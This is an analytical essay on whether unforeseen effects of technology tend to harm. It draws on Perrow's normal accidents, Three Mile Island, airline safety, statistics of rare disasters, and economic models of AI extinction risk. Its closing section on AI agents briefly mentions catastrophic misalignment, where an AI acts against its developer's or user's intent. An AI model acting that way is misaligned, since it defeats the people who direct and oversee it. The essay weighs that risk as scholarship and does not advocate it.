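| Question | Haidt and Twenge's side | Odgers, Orben and Przybylski's side | Do they differ? |
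|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen by whom? | Early critics in general terms; the companies knew from their own research | Early critics, who say much the same about every new medium | Partly |
| Good or bad? | Bad for teenagers, especially girls | Mixed; bad for some, helpful for others | Yes |
| Size | More than ten million young Americans harmed each year | Under half a per cent of the variation in wellbeing | Yes |
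| Reversible? | Mood improves within weeks, but harm during puberty may last, and it is hard to leave alone | For users who are harmed, probably; no good evidence of lasting damage to the brain | Partly |
| Denominator known? | No | No; past panics are examples, not a full count | No |

The two entries for size are estimates of different things. Haidt and Rausch reach ten million by including every kind of harm, from blackmail to lost sleep, and 45% of American teenagers say social media makes them lose sleep. The sceptics' figure is about average wellbeing, which would barely change even if blackmail ruined thousands of lives.

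On present evidence, heavy social media use probably does some harm to the average teenager's mental health, and more to some girls. It is much less certain that social media caused most of the decline since 2012. Someone counting surprises could reasonably record social media as a harm of disputed size, then check whether the share of surprises that were harmful changes much without it.

Such a count would still be a poor summary of social media as a whole, because it would leave out the main benefit, keeping in touch with friends. The founders intended that benefit, so it isn't a surprise.

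## Normal accidents: failures from unforeseen interactions

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave a theoretical reason to expect some surprises to be harmful. He argued that in certain kinds of machinery, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and that better training and equipment can't rule this out. He called the result a normal accident, or system accident, using "normal" to mean inevitable rather than common. His 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, contrasts it with the component failure accident, which is far more frequent, involves no such unexpected combination, and is preventable.

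### Complexity and coupling

Perrow sorted systems by two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which a system has if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one is complex in this sense. In a linear system, by contrast, trouble at one point affects other points in an obvious order.

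A system is tightly coupled if one event follows another quickly, in a fixed sequence, with little slack. Loose coupling gives people time to stop, improvise or find a substitute.

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam: the cause of a failure is easy to understand, but nobody can stop the water | Nuclear power plant: operators may not understand a failure, and have little time to find out |
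| **Loose coupling** | Post office: a delay is obvious and the letters can wait | University: departments affect one another in odd ways, but someone can cover for an absent teacher |

Perrow expected normal accidents in the top right cell, where he also put aircraft, chemical plants and space missions. These systems are also hard to manage, because a fast response requires central command, but the person closest to a puzzling fault is usually the one who can work it out. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once.

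### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. In the plant's second reactor, water under high pressure carried heat from the core to steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held steam above water, kept the reactor water at a steady pressure.

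| Time from the start | What happened | What the operators could see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The feedwater pumps stopped, probably because water had leaked into an air line that controlled some valves | Alarms and an automatic turbine shutdown |
| Within 8 seconds | Pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down | The normal response to a lost turbine |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should have closed but stuck open | A light suggesting that it had closed |
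| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps were running, but two closed valves blocked the water | Pumps running; a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights |
| 2 to 6 minutes | Reactor water escaped and the rest began to boil, and steam pushed water up into the pressurizer | The pressurizer filling, as if there were too much water |
| 75 to 100 minutes | The main coolant pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam | Pumps in danger of damage, so the operators switched them off |
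| 2 hours 22 minutes | Someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak | Pressure rising again |

The operators made their worst mistake about four and a half minutes into the accident, when they cut the flow of water from the emergency pumps into the reactor to a trickle. They had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. No instrument measured the water level in the core, so the level in the pressurizer was their best guide. That level normally rose and fell with the pressure, but now it was high while the pressure was low, a combination that one of the plant's senior engineers said he had never seen.

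Other clues were hard to read. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but it was usually hot because the valve had been leaking for weeks. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost over a third of its coolant, and more than half the core eventually melted. The building around the reactor contained nearly all the radioactive material. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small amount released had no detectable effects on anyone's health.

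Perrow counts four failures and says the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week after the accident, lists six, so the number depends on what counts as a separate failure.

Some of the confusion came from safety equipment. The relief valve was a safety device, and it had stuck once before. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) explains that the company responded by installing the light, which showed only whether the valve had received a signal to close. After the accident, experts told operators to keep the emergency water running in such cases. Those instructions proved dangerous at another plant a few months later, so the experts moved back toward the old ones. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial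 meltdown. A safeguard can therefore add interactions, but these cases don't show that safeguards usually do more harm than good. At Three Mile Island, the thick containment building probably prevented a disaster.

### Why an unforeseen interaction might lean towards harm

Perrow didn't discuss priors, but his theory suggests an argument for an asymmetric one:

1. A complex system has more possible interactions than its designers can check.
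2. The system works only within a narrow range of states.
3. So an interaction that nobody foresaw is more likely to break the system than to improve it.

The first premise is largely arithmetic. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of parts and about 166 million possible groups of three. Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves, and operators testified that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times for no good reason. But most parts of a machine never affect one another, and engineers can keep dangerous combinations apart with walls and separate circuits. Connections between systems are often looser still. Perrow noticed that the computer failures of January 2000 stayed isolated, and concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. The premise is therefore more convincing for a reactor than for an economy.

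Biology offers some evidence for the second premise. In 2004 Rafael Sanjuán, Andrés Moya and Santiago Elena made 48 random single-letter changes to the genes of a virus, one at a time. Thirteen made no measurable difference. Of the 35 that had an effect, 33 (94%) killed or weakened the virus and two helped it. Viruses and power stations are very different, but both already work well, so a random change has many more ways to harm them than to improve them. The premise is weaker for systems that can work in many different ways. Perrow remarks that universities, for example, value unexpected interactions.

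The conclusion can apply only to interactions that noticeably change how the system performs, because most faults have no effect at all. In 1981 Perrow wrote that "fortuitous events are always more plentiful than unfortuitous ones", since backup parts absorb most of what goes wrong. The conclusion is also hard to check against experience, because no commission investigates when two faults cancel each other out. Perrow complained that after an accident, investigators blame conditions A and B without looking for plants that had both and ran safely.

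With that qualification, the argument seems sound for a finished machine in operation. We can't infer from it how often such interactions occur or whether good management can catch them.

### Can good organisations prevent them?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that good management could catch most such failures. In the 1980s they began studying organisations that did dangerous, complicated work with few accidents, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw a problem could stop a landing. In busy periods, authority passed from senior officers to whoever knew most about the task. The carriers seemed to combine central command with local judgement, which Perrow had thought close to impossible. The Berkeley group, whose approach became known as high reliability theory,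 also stressed constant training and learning from mistakes.

But they chose organisations with good records, much as Hirschman chose projects that had overcome their difficulties. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many organisations with the same habits have had disasters.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned it into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his headlights.

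Sagan found many such near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better than high reliability theory did. Military units often had reasons to hide mistakes instead of learning from them. But none of these incidents caused an accidental nuclear explosion, so a believer in high reliability theory can cite the same history as a success. The near misses are good evidence that faults combine in unplanned ways, but weaker evidence that a catastrophe was bound to follow.

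Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues object to the definitions that both camps use. Air traffic control, for example, is not tightly coupled, because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. Its good record therefore isn't evidence against Perrow's theory, and Perrow himself wrote that separation rules had loosened the system. Leveson also objects to treating accidents as combinations of failures. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines. The legs and the software both did what their designers specified. If Leveson is right, harmful interactions can occur even when nothing is broken, which strengthens the first premise of the argument above.

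### How many accidents does the theory explain?

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. Hopkins goes further in *Issues in safety science*, saying that the theory fails to explain any real accident.

The criticism of Perrow's definitions has some merit. His chart puts assembly lines among the loosely coupled systems, but the sociologist John Downer calls them tightly coupled because one breakdown stops the whole line. The definitions are still usable, though. Perrow cites a study by Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and, in his view, supported the theory.

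Perrow accepts that few accidents qualify as system accidents. He says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* were not truly system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes in each. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) had claimed that these four confirmed his warnings "perfectly". His leading example is still Three Mile Island, but Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that management failures explain that accident too.

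The best evidence for Hopkins's argument comes from Perrow's own article. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency water. They found the faulty valve in time, and the reactor was running at only 9% power. An engineer from Babcock and Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. Colleagues pursued the matter for months. Eventually one of them met the responsible manager at a water cooler, who said something like "it's okay, no problem" and hurried off. The company sent the warning only after Three Mile Island.

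Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator was receiving about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and the manager had other urgent work. But this memo was easier to pick out than one report among thousands, because it described the exact mistake and several engineers had singled it out as dangerous. The blocked emergency feedwater, which had not occurred at Davis-Besse, distracted the operators but had no significant effect on the outcome. So the best-known normal accident was unanticipated by the operators but much less so by the reactor's manufacturer, which makes it more like leaded petrol than CFCs.

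### When the engineering knowledge is wrong

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) describes another kind of accident he considers unavoidable, the epistemic accident, in which engineers rely on a belief that they have good reason to hold but that turns out to be false.

His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on 28 April 1988. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had designed the metal skin with reinforcing straps ten inches apart, so that a crack would stop at the straps and open a small flap, letting the air out safely. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed inspectors would find any crack long before it grew that far.

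Boeing had tested the design by pressurising half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice its intended life, without causing any major cracks. But the test section was new, properly glued and kept in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew short trips in salty air, and salt water had seeped between its badly glued sheets. Tiny cracks formed around neighbouring rivets and suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop.

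The official investigators blamed Aloha Airlines' maintenance for the 1988 fuselage failure, but Downer thinks the warning signs became visible only once engineers knew what to look for. No test can reproduce every combination of age, climate and manufacturing fault, so engineers have to decide which combinations to leave out. The harm from CFCs also fits Downer's definition of an epistemic accident, since chemists in 1930 had good reasons to think CFCs were harmless.

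Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common with new designs and materials, and to recur until someone corrects the mistake. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 because of metal fatigue, and investigators did not recover enough wreckage to find out why until after the second. Downer thinks normal accidents almost never recur and that people can learn little from them. That is doubtful, because much of what happened at Three Mile Island had already happened at Davis-Besse.

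Mistaken beliefs of this kind are also a reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones. The 737's roof tore off because the aluminium was weaker than engineers believed. If it had been stronger than they believed, the plane would have flown as usual and nobody would have noticed the error.

### Why flying became so much safer

Perrow put aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, so airline safety is an obvious test of his theory. In 2024 Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published estimates of passengers' risk of death each time they board a commercial flight.

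| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold over half a century. The airlines' trade association, IATA, counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. The next year was worse because one Air India crash killed 241 people on board, but that does little to change the long-term trend.

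Perrow's forecasts were too gloomy. In 2001 he wrote that growth in air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". Passenger numbers have since more than doubled, and such accidents happen much less than once a month. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. "Near accident" is too vague to score, but no American commercial reactor has melted down since 1981.

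The airline figures show that effort can make such a system much safer. They don't refute the theory's claim that some accidents are inevitable, but hardly any accident rate could, which is a weakness of the theory. In the same 2001 entry, Perrow also accepted that commercial flying was "about as safe as anything risky can be".

Downer attributes the improvement largely to decades of learning from hundreds of crashes and thousands of deaths. Manufacturers also changed their designs slowly, because a new material would make some of that experience useless. After Boeing added new flight-control software to the 737 MAX, two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Even so, those years fall in the safest period in the table.

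This way of learning requires many failures, each small enough for the industry to survive. Airlines can ground one model and keep flying the others. The nuclear industry has only a few hundred reactors and could not survive hundreds of meltdowns. It isn't clear whether AI developers will be more like the airlines or the nuclear industry.

### What the theory leaves out

Perrow's theory concerns failures within a working system, so it doesn't cover the new uses that people find for a technology. Those uses also often depend on unforeseen interactions, such as the pairing of lasers with glass fibres. Telephone companies could try that pairing and adopt it only if it worked, but the operators at Three Mile Island couldn't choose whether the stuck valve would coincide with the misleading light.

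Perrow thus gives a reason to expect harm when the parts of a finished machine interact in unplanned ways, but not when people can try a new combination and reject it. Even inside a working system, some unplanned interactions help. Perrow wrote in 2001 that researchers had yet to study this "more positive side", in which operators, and even customers, work around a failure in ways no engineer had designed.

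## Weighing rare irreversible harms against many small benefits

Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect certain surprises to be harmful, but the total effect of surprises also depends on how large each one is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 technologies have one surprise each. Seventy of the surprises are good and worth +1 each, 29 are bad and worth −1 each, and one is a disaster worth −100. The total is 70 − 29 − 100 = −59, even though most of the surprises are good. The disaster is a tail harm, a very rare harm large enough to dominate the total.

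Someone who had studied only the other 99 technologies would have found an average surprise of 41 ÷ 99, or about +0.41, and would probably have recommended going ahead. That advice is right only if disasters are rare enough. If each technology has a chance *p* of a disaster worth −100, the gains and losses balance when:

(1 − *p*) × 0.41 = *p* × 100

The expected value is zero when the chance of disaster is about 0.41%, or one technology in 240. One disaster in 100 technologies doesn't prove that the true chance is higher, because the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. These people may have been unlucky, and although their total was −59, the expected value of the next technology could still be positive.

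### What a clean record proves

Now suppose there has been no disaster. If each technology has a chance *p* of causing one, the probability that *n* technologies cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would make a record with no disasters less than 5% likely. The highest value they would not reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three.

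After 100 technologies without a disaster, the upper limit on the chance of one is therefore about 3%, seven times the break-even chance of 0.41%. If the true chance were 3%, the average technology would do harm worth 2.6 units, even though no one had yet seen any sign of it. Ruling out a chance as high as 0.41% would take about 730 technologies without a disaster, and more if the possible disaster were larger.

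| Loss from the disaster | Break-even chance per technology | Clean cases needed to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 75 |
| 100 | 0.41% | 730 |
| 1,000 | 0.041% | 7,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000041% | 7.2 million |

An industry might produce enough cases to rule out the smaller losses. No record could be long enough to rule out the largest.

The upper limit is different from a best guess, which depends largely on prior beliefs when there are so few cases. Someone who initially thought every value of *p* equally likely would, after 100 cases without a disaster, put the chance of disaster next time at one in 102. That is still above the break-even chance, but the starting assumption was very pessimistic. Someone with good reasons to think disasters nearly impossible could reasonably go ahead with no record at all.

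The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent and equally dangerous. We learn almost nothing about the risk of engineered viruses from a thousand harmless kitchen gadgets, so the number of comparable cases is much smaller than the number of inventions.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and Bostrom considers the total effect of technology so far "overwhelmingly positive".

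Bostrom attributes the absence of black balls to luck rather than careful policy. Nuclear weapons turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make, but physicists in the early 1930s could not have known this. If people could have made a bomb at home from common materials, cities might not have survived. Bostrom hypothesizes that continued development will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. He regards this as an open question, but thinks nobody can be confident that the hypothesis is false.

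*A toy model for technological existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the risk over the next century as the chance of drawing a black ball from an urn when all the earlier balls were other colours. The rule of three applies to such a model. But inventors don't draw blindly, and one invention can change the effects of another. Faster vaccine production, for example, would make an engineered virus less dangerous. On the other hand, biologists can now attempt things that nobody could in 1900, so the older draws may make the urn look safer than it is.

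### Ruin, tinkering and the risks of precaution

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, thinks averages are the wrong tool when a loss could mean ruin, because nobody would be left to benefit from later gains. If each new technology carried a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be 37%, and of surviving 500, under 1%, however large the unexpected benefits were.

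Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that an action suspected of risking severe global harm should be forbidden unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. The people proposing the action would have to prove its safety. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but consider the harm from nuclear power comparatively limited.

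A clean record can't make us nearly certain that a technology is safe, so any proof would have to come from understanding how it works. The rule also depends heavily on what counts as a reasonable suspicion. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. That is reassuring about eating them, but Taleb is concerned about a rare ecological disaster, which two decades of harvests can't rule out.

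Taleb is far more optimistic about small experiments. In *Antifragile* (2012) he praises tinkering in which each failure costs little and a success can be worth a great deal. If 100 tinkerers spend $1,000 each, 99 fail and one earns $1 million, the group is $900,000 ahead. This is the reverse of the tally above. A sample of ordinary surprises can miss a rare large benefit as easily as a rare disaster. Taleb's criterion is whether one person's failure can ruin everyone else.

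Cass Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Blocking genetically modified crops may deprive people of cheaper or more nutritious food, and restricting nuclear power may mean burning more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

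He still favours special precautions against catastrophes when nobody can estimate their probability, provided people also consider the downsides of the precautions. This brings him closer to Taleb than their reputations suggest. Taleb could reply that cheaper food is a limited benefit while ruin is an unlimited loss, but that argument fails when the forbidden technology might itself prevent a catastrophe, as a new kind of vaccine could.

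### Growth so far, and Clancy's estimate for science

The best evidence that technology's total effect has been positive is that people have become much richer and live much longer. World income per person rose from $5,760 in 1970 to $16,552 in 2019, at 2017 prices (Matt Clancy, 2023, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). Over the same period, life expectancy rose from 56.1 years to 72.8. The life expectancy figures already reflect deaths from technologies such as leaded petrol.

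They are weaker evidence about surprises, because people intended most of the gains. They also leave out dangers that people happened to escape, so they don't show how likely disaster was.

Clancy, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to include such a danger by asking whether the world would be better off if science stopped for one year. Stopping would delay by a year the point at which small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature, but people in future would have slightly lower incomes and shorter lives.

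He starts with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.26% through better health. It also exposes the child to one more dangerous year, with an extra chance *d* of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The year of science breaks even when 2*d* = 0.125% + 0.26%, or when *d* is about 0.2%.

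In the full model, discoveries take 20 years to become technologies and another 54 to spread around the world, for a total of 74 years to reach the average person. Clancy attributes 56% of the gains in life expectancy to science and assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply. With a realistic model of health, the break-even danger is 0.13% a year, somewhat more than the share of the world's population that Covid killed in 2021.

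To estimate the actual danger, Clancy used forecasts from a tournament that included 14 biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have good records on short-term questions. The table shows his results with the realistic health model. The return is the value of a dollar spent on science relative to a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| | No new danger | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
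|---|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of death per person per year | 0 | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Return on science, ignoring extinction | 69 times | 68 times | 48 times |
| Risk of human extinction per year | 0 | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future above which pausing is better | – | About 19,000 years of today's world welfare | 95 years of today's world welfare |

Science is easily worth the danger if extinction is impossible. Otherwise, the answer depends on how much the distant future matters and on the risk of extinction, for which the two groups' forecasts differ about 140-fold. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. He based his estimate of the benefits largely on the historical record, but nobody can estimate the extinction risk that way. His estimate of the danger covers engineered viruses, which people have already foreseen, so any danger nobody has thought of would add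 to it.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. Running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and a gain of 10%.

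As people get richer, they value their lives more, so the cost of the risk rises. They should stop when it reaches 10%. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the cost is already 12%. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up" to illustrate the trade-off.

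He therefore used a second model to calculate the largest one-time risk worth taking. He assumed that without AI, growth is 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, growth is 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve.

| γ | Largest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% |

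Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit when γ is above 1. Longer lives raise it much more, since they directly offset the risk of death. But Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, because only extinction prevents recovery. Anyone who considers extinction worse for that reason should accept less risk than the table shows.

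These limits matter because actual estimates of the risk fall near them. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With γ at 2, either estimate exceeds the limit if AI only speeds up growth, but is well within it if AI also halves the death rate.

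In the 2025 paper, Jones considers spending money to reduce the risk. He assumes that the chance of extinction over ten years is 1%, that half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing. Across simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged over 8%. How well such spending works is a guess, and if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the right amount can be zero.

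### Can survivors trust their own record?

No one can find their own extinction in the historical record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. Their example is a volcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of occurring in each period and leaves humanity only a 10% chance of survival. In any period that humanity survives, the chance that an eruption took place is:

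(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors would typically find eruptions in about one period in 11, although the true rate is one in two. The record appears to understate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation takes the danger as known and works out what survivors would see, but real survivors have to infer the danger from what they see, including the fact that they survived.

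Suppose the survivors find one eruption in 11 periods and compare a true rate of one in two with a true rate of one in 11. The probability that humanity survives all 11 periods is about 0.14% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Given survival, finding exactly one eruption favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 70 to 1, so the survivors should believe that the true rate is roughly the one in 11 shown in the record.

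The disagreement comes partly from an analogy with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But Thomas points out that if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish. He thinks long survival is evidence of the same kind. He also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from safety and would have existed whatever happened here. She has essentially the same evidence about eruptions as we do, so she should reach the same estimate.

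Thomas's argument relies on a disputed view of what people can learn from the fact that they exist, but it seems right for this purpose. Even so, a short record of survival can rule out only high risks. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years, so by the rule of three the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below one in 67,000. That limit doesn't apply to dangers people have only recently created. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945, but the same rule shows only that the annual chance of such use is probably below about 3.7%.

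### Near misses

Near misses give some evidence of risk where there have been no disasters. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite warning that five American missiles were on their way, and correctly reported it as a false alarm. We can estimate the risk of disaster by multiplying how often such events happen by the chance that each would have ended in disaster.

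Suppose historians find ten near misses in 80 years (an invented number). If each had a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, the risk was 0.25% a year, and if each had a 10% chance, it was 1.25%. Thomas's volcano watchers know how deadly each eruption is, but nobody knows how close Petrov came to reporting a real attack, or what his superiors would have done. If we know only that all ten ended safely, we can rule out a chance above about 26% for each. That gives an upper limit of 3.2% a year, barely lower than the limit we would get by ignoring the near misses.

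Historical cases can help show that a danger is possible. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen said that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. The chemists who chose chlorine in 1930 did not know this, so it was partly luck that the harm developed slowly enough to stop.

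### The classes compared

In the classes of technology with the best counts of total cases, the worst surprises have affected only a drug's patients and their children, a region's wildlife, or a project's budget and neighbours. These classes can therefore help estimate how often surprises are harmful, but not the chance of a harm large enough to outweigh everything else.

| Class | Denominator known? | Harmful share of surprises | Size | Reversible? |
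|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol and CFCs | No; famous cases | Unknown for technology generally | Very large, across whole countries or the planet | Largely, over decades; not for many of the people harmed |
| Lucky discoveries | Partly | Zero by definition | Some very large benefits | Researchers can discard bad results |
| Remedies that might backfire | No | Unknown; complete reversals seem rare | Usually part of the intended benefit | Often, though resistance to antibiotics is hard to undo |
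| Approved drugs | Yes | 30–45% in most comparisons for one family of drugs | From minor symptoms to death | Regulators can withdraw the drug; some injuries are permanent |
| Biological control | Mostly, but few checks for harm | Unknown; about 13% of weed agents attacked other plants and under 1% did serious damage | Up to the loss of local species | Rarely |
| Large public projects | Partly | About 80% net harmful in one study; near balance on average in another | Mostly money | Hardly, once built |
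| Social media | No; a single technology | Disputed | Small average effects on very many people, severe for some | Partly |
| Complex machinery | Flights, yes; helpful interactions, no | Unknown, but probably high | Up to hundreds of deaths in an air crash | Engineers can fix the design, but not undo the deaths |
| Technologies that could end civilisation | Too few comparable cases | No such disaster so far | Could exceed all the gains | No |

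## Whether the record carries over to AI agents

None of these classes consists of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act on computers or the world with limited supervision. People still appeal to the history of technology when they argue about AI. One of the sharpest exchanges was about what to conclude when nobody can predict a technology's effects.

### Cowen, Alexander and the printing press

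The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea what would follow, and that nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also suspected that long arguments about an open future tend to become pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a world in which everything fits together. He thought Americans should "take the plunge" because the long period without radical technological change was ending anyway.

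In the same post, Cowen expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, so he is less agnostic than this sounds. His main evidence is the printing press and fire, which are famous because they mattered so much. He does count costs, such as the wars of religion, but two successes can't show how often such technologies do more good than harm. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) also forecast unprecedented flourishing, alongside a crisis over what it is to be a person.

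In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander called it a fallacy to reason that things will be fine because nobody knows what will happen. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching, he argued, nobody would conclude that it was harmless just because they couldn't say what it would do. Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving extinction 1% doesn't work either, because the outcomes need not be equally likely. Alexander argued that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true, and that any other number needs a specific case behind it. He put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%.

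That rule is hard to apply to extinction, because the result depends on how we divide the alternatives. It suits a question with two symmetrical answers, such as whether an unforeseen effect will be harmful or beneficial.

Cowen concedes that people can predict short-term effects, though imperfectly. *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn* points out that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. Cowen's argument is therefore strong against detailed forecasts of life with AI in 2060 but weak against a warning about what a particular system might do next month.

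### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be profound but to take decades, because firms have to build products and people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption would leave time to notice harms and correct them. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its developer's or user's intent with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero.

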